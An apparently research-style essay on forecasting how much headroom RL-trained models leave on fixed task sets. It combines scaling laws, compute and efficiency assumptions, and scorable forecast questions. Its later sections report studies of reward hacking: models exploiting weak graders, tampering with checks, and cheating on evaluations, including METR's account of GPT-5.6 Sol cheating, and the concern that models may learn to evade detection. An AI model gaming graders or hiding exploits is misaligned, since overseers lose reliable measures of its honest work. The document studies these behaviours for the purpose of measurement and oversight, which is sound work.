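A program's average results can also hide a severe weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. Each opponent started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. One opponent, trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into losing a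 large ring of stones. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the opponent won 72% of the time. Yet the adversarial opponents were otherwise weak at Go and lost to amateurs.

Such a win rate sets a lower bound on exploitability, which is how much better an ideal opponent would do against a policy than against perfect play. A perfect player playing each colour equally often would score at least 50% against anyone. If KataGo scores 3% against one opponent with the same colour split, its worst-case score is at least 47 percentage points below what perfect play guarantees. Its slack may still be tiny in the average game against strong players.

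KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training in December 2022, which worked against the original opponent. But *Beyond the Board*, from the research organisation FAR AI, describes a new opponent that used a similar strategy to beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 search steps per move and 27% at 65,536. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes another new opponent that won 91% of games at 512 steps by repeatedly getting KataGo to give away two stones, though more search weakened this attack.

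In the published version of that work, Tseng, McLean and colleagues report testing three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained against the defended program.

The games suggest that scores on a fixed objective can get extremely close to the maximum in typical positions, especially with search, but that rare positions and hostile opponents reveal much larger gaps. Anyone forecasting low slack therefore has to specify which situations the forecast covers.

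Applying the error rates to language models would be a mistake. Chess and Go have exact rules, and a program can play millions of games that each take little compute and have a perfect referee. Software projects and office work have neither a tablebase nor a grader that is always right. The Go attackers could practise against a frozen opponent and consult its network, while most training tasks for language models have no opponent. Winning is also the whole purpose of a game program, so these results don't show what happens to qualities that a proxy omits.

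### What a persistent gap would mean

Tasks still matter after developers stop training on them. For example, people will still want models to fix ordinary bugs once those bugs are too easy to be useful for training. Predicting when models will do such work reliably requires a forecast for old tasks. The evidence on those tasks mostly points towards saturation, though sometimes well below a perfect score.

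Dropping mastered tasks may itself leave a small gap. Suppose a policy trains on 700 sound tasks, and each one is dropped as soon as its pass rate reaches 90%. The policy would then pass about 630 of them at any one time, and further improvement would have to come from practice on other tasks. That may well happen, since harder tasks often exercise the same skills. Khatri and colleagues found that removing easy problems raised the ceiling on held-out problems. But a forecast of 690 passes on old tasks depends on this kind of transfer.

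A gap that stays open is also only weak evidence that optimization is gentle. The factor √(k(G − k))/G is largest when half the attempts pass, so a developer who holds the pass rate at 50% keeps each task where it exerts the most pressure on the policy. Training on a constantly changing set of tasks with 50 points of slack could therefore apply much more cumulative pressure than training on a fixed set with zero slack and a modest pass mark.

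That pressure can still reduce whatever the reward omits. In the earlier example of a policy with 10 units of effort, people valued correct behaviour multiplied by readability. If the developer raises the pass mark for correctness from 7 to 8 and then to 9, each time the policy has nearly mastered the previous level, the average pass rate in training could stay near 50%. But once the policy no longer wastes any effort, each increase takes a unit away from readability, and the value to people falls from 21 to 16 to 9.

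The result is different if the policy's capacity grows too. With 12 units of effort instead of 10, it could put 9 into correctness and still keep 3 for readability, for a value of 27. In this most hopeful version of the persistence view, the policy becomes capable enough to meet the harder objective without doing worse at anything else. That could be true, but the pass rate can't confirm it, because the policy could also meet a higher standard by putting less effort into something that nobody measures.

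Whether the gap persists also depends on how developers make their objectives harder. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's reassuring result applies when people revise a proxy to cover whatever currently matters most to them. Training on harder bugs with the same kind of tests doesn't do that, because it requires more correctness but still doesn't reward readability. Adding a maintainer's review to the grade would, even if the bugs were no harder. A forecaster who expects the gap to persist should therefore ask how much of the added difficulty comes from rewarding things the old objective left out.

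## Combining the estimates into a dated forecast

A dated forecast needs one estimate for the tasks a developer used in 2026 and another for the harder tasks it may use in 2029. The calculation below produces both from growth in RL compute, a learning curve, a rising ceiling and rising task difficulty. Many of these inputs are guesses, so the calculation is most useful for finding out which guesses most affect the forecast.

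### The core calculation

Under the sigmoid law, the share of the attainable gain that a policy has yet to make is

m = 1 / (1 + (C/Cmid)^B)

A policy that has made half of its attainable gain is at Cmid. If RL compute grows fourfold a year, it is 16 times as large after two years. The missing share is then 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%, if B is 1, and 1/(1 + 256), or 0.4%, if B is 2. For a policy that has already made a share s of its gain, and whose compute grows by a factor M, the formula becomes

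m = 1 / (1 + M^B × s/(1 − s))

Suppose a policy passed 30% of tasks before RL, passes 50% now and has a ceiling of 70%. Two years later it passes 67.6% if B is 1 and 69.8% if B is 2.

The log-linear law gives much higher forecasts. A straight line with the B = 1 curve's current slope rises 23 points per tenfold increase in compute and reaches 78% after two years, well above the supposed ceiling. With the B = 2 curve's current slope, it reaches 105%, which is impossible.

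To allow for harder tasks, we can use the skill-difficulty model and subtract the rise in difficulty from the log-odds of passing. If new tasks get harder by 0.5 units a year, the policy that passes 67.6% of the old tasks passes only 43% of the new ones.

### Better methods count as extra compute

If a new training method needs half the compute to reach the same score, it has the same effect on the curve as doubling compute. M is therefore the growth in RL compute multiplied by the growth in efficiency. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a reasoning model, defines efficiency gains in pretraining similarly, as how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one. The size of the gain depends on the unit used to measure compute. One variant of the model's architecture was 3% more efficient than the chosen design when Microsoft AI counted FLOP, but 18% less efficient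 when it counted training time.

Point estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 2.8x to 60x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three low estimates: a halving of the required compute every eight months (2.8x a year), a research estimate of about 3x, and a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates around 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16x or 60x from the same data, depending on the averaging method, and forecasts about 20x over the next year, with an interval of 2x to 200x.

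None of these figures measures RL methods alone. Epoch AI warns that the published estimates don't fully capture improvements in post-training, because developers release too little data about it. It also thinks much of the measured gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. A forecast of slack already counts better tasks and better pretraining as a higher ceiling, so using the full 10x would count them twice. MIRI's figure describes how quickly the cost of reaching a given capability level falls, which may be quite different from how quickly the leading developer can go beyond that level.

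*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two measures of algorithmic progress, the reduction in compute needed to reach the same capability and the gain in capability from the same compute. Only the first gives a multiplier on compute, and no such multiplier can raise a policy above its ceiling.

The forecast below assumes that RL methods become 2x as efficient each year, the lower bound of both 80% intervals. Under the sigmoid, this rate matters less than the spread of estimates suggests. In the two-year example with B = 1, the missing share is 1.5% at 2x a year and 0.06% at 10x. The rate matters more under a log-linear law with a slope of 15 points per tenfold gain, where two years of efficiency gains add 9 points at 2x a year and 51 points at 50x.

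### Inputs for three kinds of work

Every number in this table is an assumption. The scores are for a set of tasks frozen in October 2026 with broken tasks removed, so the highest achievable score is 100%.

| Input | Maths and code with automatic scoring | Long computer-based work | Work judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before RL | 57% | 20% | 30% |
| Score in October 2026 | 90% | 50% | 40% |
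| Ceiling in October 2026 | 93% | 70% | 50% |
| Yearly growth in RL compute | 4x | 4x | 2x |
| Yearly growth in RL efficiency | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| Steepness, B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance from ceiling to full marks closed each year | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Yearly rise in difficulty of new tasks, in log-odds | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The first column is the hypothetical coding policy, which honestly passes 630 of 700 sound tasks and has a ceiling of 650. Fourfold growth in RL compute follows the trend in total training budgets. For work judged by people, the growth is twofold, because buying more chips doesn't let reviewers grade 16 times as many attempts. The values of B for maths and code are close to the 2.05 and 1.09 that Khatri and colleagues measured, but the value for work judged by people is a pure guess.

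The same experiments give a rough basis for estimating the rise in the ceiling. Switching to a larger model raised it from 0.61 to 0.71, which closed 26% of the distance to full marks, while longer attempts closed 9%. One improvement a year as big as the one from switching models would therefore roughly match the 20–30% in the first two columns. Rising difficulty depends on the supply of new tasks, which is greatest for maths and code.

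### From the inputs to the end of 2027

The end of 2027 is 1.25 years after October 2026. For long computer-based work, the calculation has five steps:

1. Effective compute grows by (4 × 2)^1.25, or 13.5 times.
2. The policy has made 30 of an attainable 50 points, so s is 0.6 and s/(1 − s) is 1.5. The missing share falls to 1/(1 + 1.5 × 13.5), or 4.7%.
3. The ceiling is now 30 points below full marks. That distance shrinks to 30 × 0.8^1.25 = 22.7 points, which puts the ceiling at 77.3%.
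4. The score is 77.3 − 0.047 × (77.3 − 20) = 74.6%, and the gap on the October 2026 tasks is about 25 points.
5. The log-odds of that score are 1.08. New tasks are 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.63 units harder, so the policy passes about 61% of them and the gap is 39 points.

Step 4 may be optimistic because it assumes that the policy keeps achieving the same share of its attainable gain as the ceiling rises. Changes that raise the ceiling can also slow training, as Khatri and colleagues found when they allowed longer attempts.

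Applying the same steps over 3.25 years, to the end of 2029, gives a gap of 15 points on the old tasks. Effective compute would have grown about 860-fold by then, but tests of fitted curves on language models have covered less than threefold growth.

One encouraging result comes from much smaller systems. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents in two game environments, Starpilot and Craftax, and extrapolated their performance over as much as a 100-fold increase in compute. The average score didn't rise smoothly enough to extrapolate, so they compared every pair of agents on the same set of levels, counted the higher score as a win, converted the win rates into Elo ratings, and extrapolated those instead. In Craftax, the rating rose by 224 points with each tenfold increase in compute, which means an agent trained with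 ten times the compute of another would win about 78% of their comparisons.

An Elo rating shows how much better one agent is than another, but not how far either is from the best possible score. Zheng and colleagues used their scaling laws to set a record on Craftax, but it was only 54.0%. They also found that the best model size on Craftax didn't always grow with compute, and they doubt that scaling laws exist for every RL environment. A forecast of slack for 2029 therefore relies on extrapolation that nobody has validated in the forecast's unit.

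### Which assumptions change the answer

The next table shows the gap for long computer-based work on the October 2026 tasks, in percentage points, when one input changes at a time.

| Change | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 15 |
| RL compute grows 1.5x a year | 31 | 16 |
| RL efficiency doesn't improve | 29 | 15 |
| RL efficiency grows 10x a year | 23 | 15 |
| B is 0.5 | 32 | 16 |
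| B is 2 | 23 | 15 |
| All progress stops for six months in 2027 | 32 | 16 |
| Today's ceiling is 60% | 31 | 19 |
| Today's ceiling is 80% | 20 | 10 |
| The ceiling never rises | 32 | 30 |
| The distance from ceiling to full marks halves each year | 16 | 3 |
| Log-linear law, 15 points per tenfold increase | 33 | 6 |
| Log-linear law, 27.6 points per tenfold increase | 19 | 0 |

Many of the inputs affect the forecast for the end of 2027. By the end of 2029, growth in compute, efficiency and steepness hardly matter under the sigmoid, because the policy is close to its ceiling in all of these cases. The forecast then depends almost entirely on how fast the ceiling rises, which is one of the least well-measured inputs. A forecaster with a week to work would do better to study ceilings than to refine an estimate of compute.

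The choice of law matters just as much. The steeper log-linear slope matches the sigmoid's current slope and would take the policy to the maximum score by October 2028. The shallower slope is close to the one Ord read from OpenAI's chart for o3. It gives the largest gap in the table at the end of 2027 but one of the smallest at the end of 2029, because a straight line doesn't level off near the maximum as a sigmoid does.

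### Why the inputs move together

Changing one input at a time is artificial because a single decision often affects several inputs. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 in August 2026, it said it had greatly increased training compute on coding while making its training environments more diverse (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). Such an investment moves a model along its curve and may also raise the ceiling. More pretraining likewise improved both the starting score and the returns to RL compute in the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues.

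The efficiency gain from an innovation can also depend on compute. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, slower growth in compute would also slow growth in measured efficiency. But Microsoft AI reports that the apparent benefits of innovations often shrink as the compute budget grows, so we can't be sure whether more compute increases or reduces the gains.

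Treating linked inputs as independent makes a forecast look more precise than it is. Suppose M is the product of three factors, and a forecaster is 80% confident that each estimate is within a factor of two of the true value. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the 80% interval for the product extends by a factor of about 3.3 either way (2 to the power √3), so a best guess of 100 would have an interval of 30 to 330. If the errors always go in the same direction, the factor is 8 and the interval is 12 to 800.

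Simulation is a partial remedy. For their cost estimates, Denain and Wu gave ranges for chip utilization and the price of a GPU-hour, then carried the uncertainty through by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with values drawn from the ranges. This is better than multiplying point guesses, but a simulation that draws linked inputs separately will still produce an interval of the wrong width. When nobody knows how strong the links are, a few scenarios that change several inputs together probably represent the uncertainty more faithfully than a single distribution.

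### Three scenarios

**Split by domain** uses the inputs in the table above for tasks frozen in October 2026.

In the **early saturation** scenario, the efficiency gain is higher, at 10x a year, the gap between the ceiling and full marks shrinks by 70% each year in all three groups, and developers don't add harder tasks.

**Persistent gap** uses the same compute, efficiency and ceilings as the split, but developers replace old tasks with harder ones at the rates in the table. The gap is measured on the tasks in training at the time.

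| Gap in percentage points | Maths and code | Long computer-based work | Work judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Early saturation, end of 2027 | 1.6 | 7 | 12 |
| Early saturation, end of 2029 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Split by domain, end of 2027 | 5 | 25 | 48 |
| Split by domain, end of 2029 | 2 | 15 | 36 |
| Persistent gap, end of 2027 | 14 | 39 | 56 |
| Persistent gap, end of 2029 | 37 | 46 | 56 |

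The split and the persistent gap describe equally capable policies, measured on different tasks. In maths and code, the gap nearly quadruples on the tasks in training while shrinking by more than three quarters on the old ones. (There is also a bleaker way for a gap to persist, which is that ceilings stop rising and the policy stays stuck on the old tasks as well.)

The hypothetical coding policy honestly passes 668 of the 700 sound tasks at the end of 2027 under the split scenario, and 689 under early saturation. It reaches the target of 690 in early 2028 under early saturation, but not until 2031 under the split. Reaching 690 by the end of 2027 would require closing about 72% of the distance between the ceiling and full marks each year.

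These dates depend heavily on how fast we assume the distance closes. With the split's inputs, which include a rate of 10% a year, work judged by people reaches 90% in about 2042. At 20% a year, it gets there around the end of 2033. We can't tell from the published evidence which rate is right, so a precise year for this group would be meaningless.

Early saturation is plausible for narrow targets. FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated within 14 months, so its ceiling must have risen very fast. The claim that ceilings will rise this fast for office work and human-judged work too is much stronger.

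Recent models' results look more like the split. Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 87.7% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, but 52.8% on the repository-level tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Part of the difference comes from broken tests. If about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and the model passed none of them, its score on the rest would be about 75%. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a September 2026 finding that GPT-6 Astra led on maths benchmarks but not on software engineering. All of these benchmarks are scored automatically, so there seems to be a split even within the first group.

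The available evidence doesn't justify assigning probabilities to the three scenarios. Which of the first two happens depends mainly on how fast ceilings rise over several years, but the published experiments estimate ceilings for particular recipes at a single point in time. The third scenario, a persistent gap, depends on which tasks developers choose to train on, and they mostly keep that private.

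### Writing a forecast that can be scored

A scorable forecast needs a fixed task set, a fixed thinking budget, a named source for the result, a date, and an interval with a stated probability. The sensitivity table's gaps for the end of 2027 range from 16 to 33 points depending on the assumptions. That range is not an 80% interval, so the forecaster still has to judge how likely the true gap is to fall outside it.

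A common scoring rule for an 80% interval adds the interval's width to ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose the result is 685 passes. An interval of 665 to 671 scores 6 + 10 × 14 = 146, while an interval of 655 to 692 scores only its width, 37. The rule penalizes both false precision and uselessly wide intervals.

Here is a well-formed question about the coding policy:

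> How many of the 700 sound tasks in the October 2026 set will the developer's best released model honestly pass on 31 December 2027? The model gets one submission per task, no feedback from the grader and at most 100,000 tokens per attempt. The answer will be the count in the outside auditor's report, and each forecast should be an 80% interval for that count.

The second example is about long computer-based work and has a yes-or-no answer, so the forecaster gives a probability instead of an interval. It assumes that an independent evaluator has frozen a private set of 400 tasks:

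> Will the evaluator's first results table of 2030 show any model on sale on 31 December 2029 completing at least 85% of the evaluator's 400 tasks from October 2026? The score is an average over four attempts per task, with at most 5 million tokens per attempt. If no table appears by 31 March 2030, the question is void.

The 85% threshold is close to the result under the split by domain, so a clear pass or fail would be evidence of how fast ceilings had risen. A 60% threshold would be much less useful because the policy passes it in every row of the sensitivity table.

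A badly formed version of the question would be "Will AI have nearly saturated computer work by 2029?" The terms "nearly" and "computer work" are undefined, and "by 2029" could mean the start or the end of the year. No source or thinking budget is specified either, so a model that reaches 85% only with 50 million tokens per task could be counted as a yes or a no. The most serious flaw is that the question leaves open whether the tasks stay fixed, so in the persistent-gap scenario the answer could be based on a gap of either 15 points or 46.

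## Reading the signs that a gap is closing

A forecaster who expects a 25-point gap in long computer-based work at the end of 2027 will see many new results before then. Five signs could suggest that the gap is closing, but each can appear while most of it is still open.

| Sign | What it looks like if the gap is closing | What else could cause it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on held-out tasks flatten | They level off near the highest honest score | A low ceiling, an unstable run, a weak grader or broken tests | Scores of released models, but rarely the curve within a run |
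| The policy always passes more tasks | Failures disappear even on the hardest tasks | Exploits, memorized answers or easier tasks | Repeated attempts on public tests, but not on training tasks |
| Outputs become less varied | The policy settles on methods that work | Entropy collapse | Repeated answers from a released model, usually with no earlier version to compare |
| Training scores rise while independent scores stall | Honest gains have run out | A weak grader, or a reward that omits something | Usually only the independent scores |
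| The policy exploits scoring errors | Honest work can earn little more reward | A shortcut that is easier than honest work | Some exploits on public tests, but few from training |

### Flat scores, solved tasks and similar answers

A flat score is good evidence that a gap has closed only if it is close to the highest score honest work can earn. The hypothetical coding policy levels off at 650 passes with 50 sound tasks still unsolved.

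A weak grader can also flatten a score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using another model to grade each answer against a checklist. With a weak grader, the medical model's score on the separate HealthBench test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint. A forecaster who saw only the first run could easily have concluded that the task left no room for improvement, when the weak grader was the cause.

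The share of tasks that a policy always passes is more useful alongside the share that it never passes, because only tasks that it sometimes passes produce a training signal. A policy that passes a task 95% of the time would pass 16 attempts in a row 44% of the time, so it takes many attempts to establish that a policy always passes a task. Because developers drop mastered tasks, the share of always-passed tasks in training may also stay flat while the policy improves, and the number of tasks dropped would be a better sign.

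Falling variety in a policy's answers is very weak evidence about slack by itself, because most of the entropy loss tends to come early in training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes standard RL objectives as favouring narrow, repetitive patterns under sustained pressure. It would help to know which tasks are losing variety. When a policy's answers become alike, it may have found a good method if it solves the task, but it has probably stopped exploring if it keeps failing.

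### The over-optimization curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement of a proxy score diverging from a truer score. They studied reward models, which learn from comparisons of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used the labels to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

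They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and R as the gain in the gold score, the results for reinforcement learning followed

R = d(α − β·log d)

where α and β are fitted constants. Differentiating gives α − β·log d − β, which is zero at

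d = exp(α/β − 1).

The gold score rises with optimization up to this distance, then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the peak is at a distance of about 4.5, or a KL divergence of 20 nats. Larger proxy models had a lower β and about the same α, which moves the peak outward. If β falls to 0.3, the peak moves to about 10.3.

The formula also shows why a stalled score is hard to interpret. If x is the distance as a multiple of the peak distance, the policy has x(1 − log x) times the maximum gain. That is 85% at half the peak distance, 89% at one and a half times, 61% at twice and zero at about 2.7 times. As x goes from 0.5 to 1.5, the gold score changes little, while a proxy score that grows in proportion to d triples. An evaluator with only a few noisy checkpoints would see a plateau and couldn't tell which side of the peak the policy was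 on.

Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when it wasn't penalized. Doubling the length of a run therefore roughly doubles d, the square root of KL divergence. But they warn against using KL divergence to compare different training methods, and they expect that their laws may break down once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy. Their gold model also can't capture differences between the labels and what people really want.

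*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a follow-up, also accounts for the amount of preference data. In its model, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. More data therefore raises the limit only slowly. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the paper's upper bound on the gain by only about 24%. For work judged by people, an independent score that has stopped rising may just mean that the developer needs more human feedback.

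### Exploitation as training continues

Newer experiments show the same divergence with graders that check answers directly. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a rule that explains which trains in a set of examples travel east. A loose grader accepts a list of the eastbound trains, even though a list isn't a rule. A strict grader renames the trains first, so the list fails. The researchers trained two copies of a model, one with each grader. A gap between the loose and strict scores appeared midway through training with the loose grader and kept widening, but it stayed near zero with the strict one.

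Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the new reward was undeserved by counting the newly credited checklist points that three stronger models all rejected. With the weak grader, the undeserved share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. Even the strong grader didn't fix omissions from the checklists. Judges using the checklists preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original, which was more concise and more often factually correct.

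Total reward can rise while honest performance falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the condition for this: the loss from a growing share of exploits outweighs the gain from more passes. For example, if the pass rate rises from 60% to 70% while exploits grow from 10% to 30% of passes, honest passes fall from 54% to 49% of attempts.

Exploits can also distort held-out scores. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models trained in one flawed environment also produced more exploit-like solutions on HumanEval, a separate coding test. For one coding model, the rate rose from 4% before training to 41% after fine-tuning and RL. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a similar problem in independent evaluations, where Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking one website lowered their performance by about 15%.

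More RL doesn't always increase exploitation. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested two views, that models inherit exploits from pretraining and that RL amplifies them. They used a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems, each with one wrong answer that the grader accepted. Before RL, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem, RL cut this share to about 3%, because that answer was penalized on the other problems. When the same wrong answer worked on every problem, the share ended at about 16%, a rise within the margin of error. Larger training steps produced a much bigger rise. The number of broken tests may therefore matter less than whether one trick works on many of them.

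Evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found exploits in 0.6% of runs by DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% of runs by DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share the same pretraining. This suggests that RL raises the rate, but the models differ in all of their post-training, not just in RL. Closing some of the loopholes cut exploit rates by 88% in relative terms without hurting task success, so a falling exploit rate may reflect better environments rather than a more honest model. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) declines to infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons. None of these experiments gives forecasters a formula for predicting exploit rates from frontier RL compute.

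### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task ruled out. The result depends on what one does with those attempts:

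| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is nearly seven working weeks, about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

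A time horizon has no maximum, so it doesn't measure slack directly, but estimating one involves the same choice about how to count cheating as for the coding policy. Counting cheating as success measures performance on the objective as written, while counting it as failure measures honest performance. The second option may underestimate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

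If a later model cheats less, that doesn't necessarily show that the gap is closing. METR would be more worried if cheating became much rarer, because models might have learned to evade detection. The wording of prompts and task instructions can also change the rate of cheating. A confidentiality agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its post, although METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

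### Near the optimum, or an early shortcut?

There is a good argument that exploitation is a sign of shrinking slack, because every additional pass, honest or not, brings the policy closer to the maximum of the objective as written. Exploits also show that the policy has found reward that honest work misses. If honest gains were running out, exploits should make up more of the new reward and be concentrated on the hardest tasks. Both patterns occur. Of the 498 shortcuts that Helff and colleagues counted across models, 458 came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), exploitation rose with difficulty for most of the five models and three games tested.

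A task can be too hard for a policy at any stage of training, and a shortcut may then be the easiest way to get reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models coding problems and the ability to tamper with the grader. Successful exploitation took over after about 25 training steps, while the models could still solve few of the problems honestly. On easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them honestly and never switched. When the researchers limited how many correct attempts could count towards each update, exploitation took over sooner. In these runs, the models still had most of their room for honest improvement left. Wu and Tang acknowledge that their setup made cheating unusually easy, so the timing probably doesn't carry over to better-protected environments.

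The training recipe also affects when exploitation takes over, which *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are exploits. Across 325 RL runs on models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, a higher initial exploit rate didn't reliably lead to an earlier takeover, and the timing varied between runs of the same recipe. Takeover could come earlier with more attempts per problem, because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit. It also tended to come earlier when training started with easy problems, perhaps because honest successes are rare once only hard problems remain.

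Exploitation is therefore evidence of progress on the objective as written, but weak evidence about the honest gap. Suppose two coding policies each pass 710 of the 1,000 tasks. One has 690 honest passes and 20 exploits, and the other has 430 honest passes and 280 exploits. Both are 290 passes short of the maximum as written, but they are 10 and 270 passes short of the honest maximum of 700. Repairing the broken tests and rerunning both policies would reveal the difference.

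### What developers would have to publish

Even a complete training log can't show whether the grader accepted wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases with the same grader and the same accepted answers. All of those answers are correct in one case, and some are wrong in the other. The grader gives the same rewards in both, so the training and its logs are identical. To tell the cases apart, someone has to check accepted answers against information that the grader didn't use.

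To show whether a gap is closing, developers would have to publish the following figures for each major model:

- Scores on a frozen, held-out task set at several points in RL training, with the compute used, the token budget and the share of attempts cut off by the length limit.
- Training reward and an independent score at the same checkpoints.
- The number of tasks that the policy always, sometimes and never passes, including tasks dropped from training, with the number of attempts per task.
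- A measure of output variety, such as entropy, reported separately for solved and unsolved tasks.
- The share of passing attempts that are exploits, from an outside audit of a random sample, and the score after repairing the loopholes.

*EvalSafetyGap* offers a useful standard for reporting exploit rates. A report should state what it counts, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, how reviewers decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted after the loophole was closed.

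The audit is probably the most valuable item, and it can be small. If auditors checked 200 of the coding policy's 630 passes at random and found 20 exploits, the best estimate would be 567 honest passes, give or take about 20. The policy would then be about 133 tasks short of honest full marks instead of 70.
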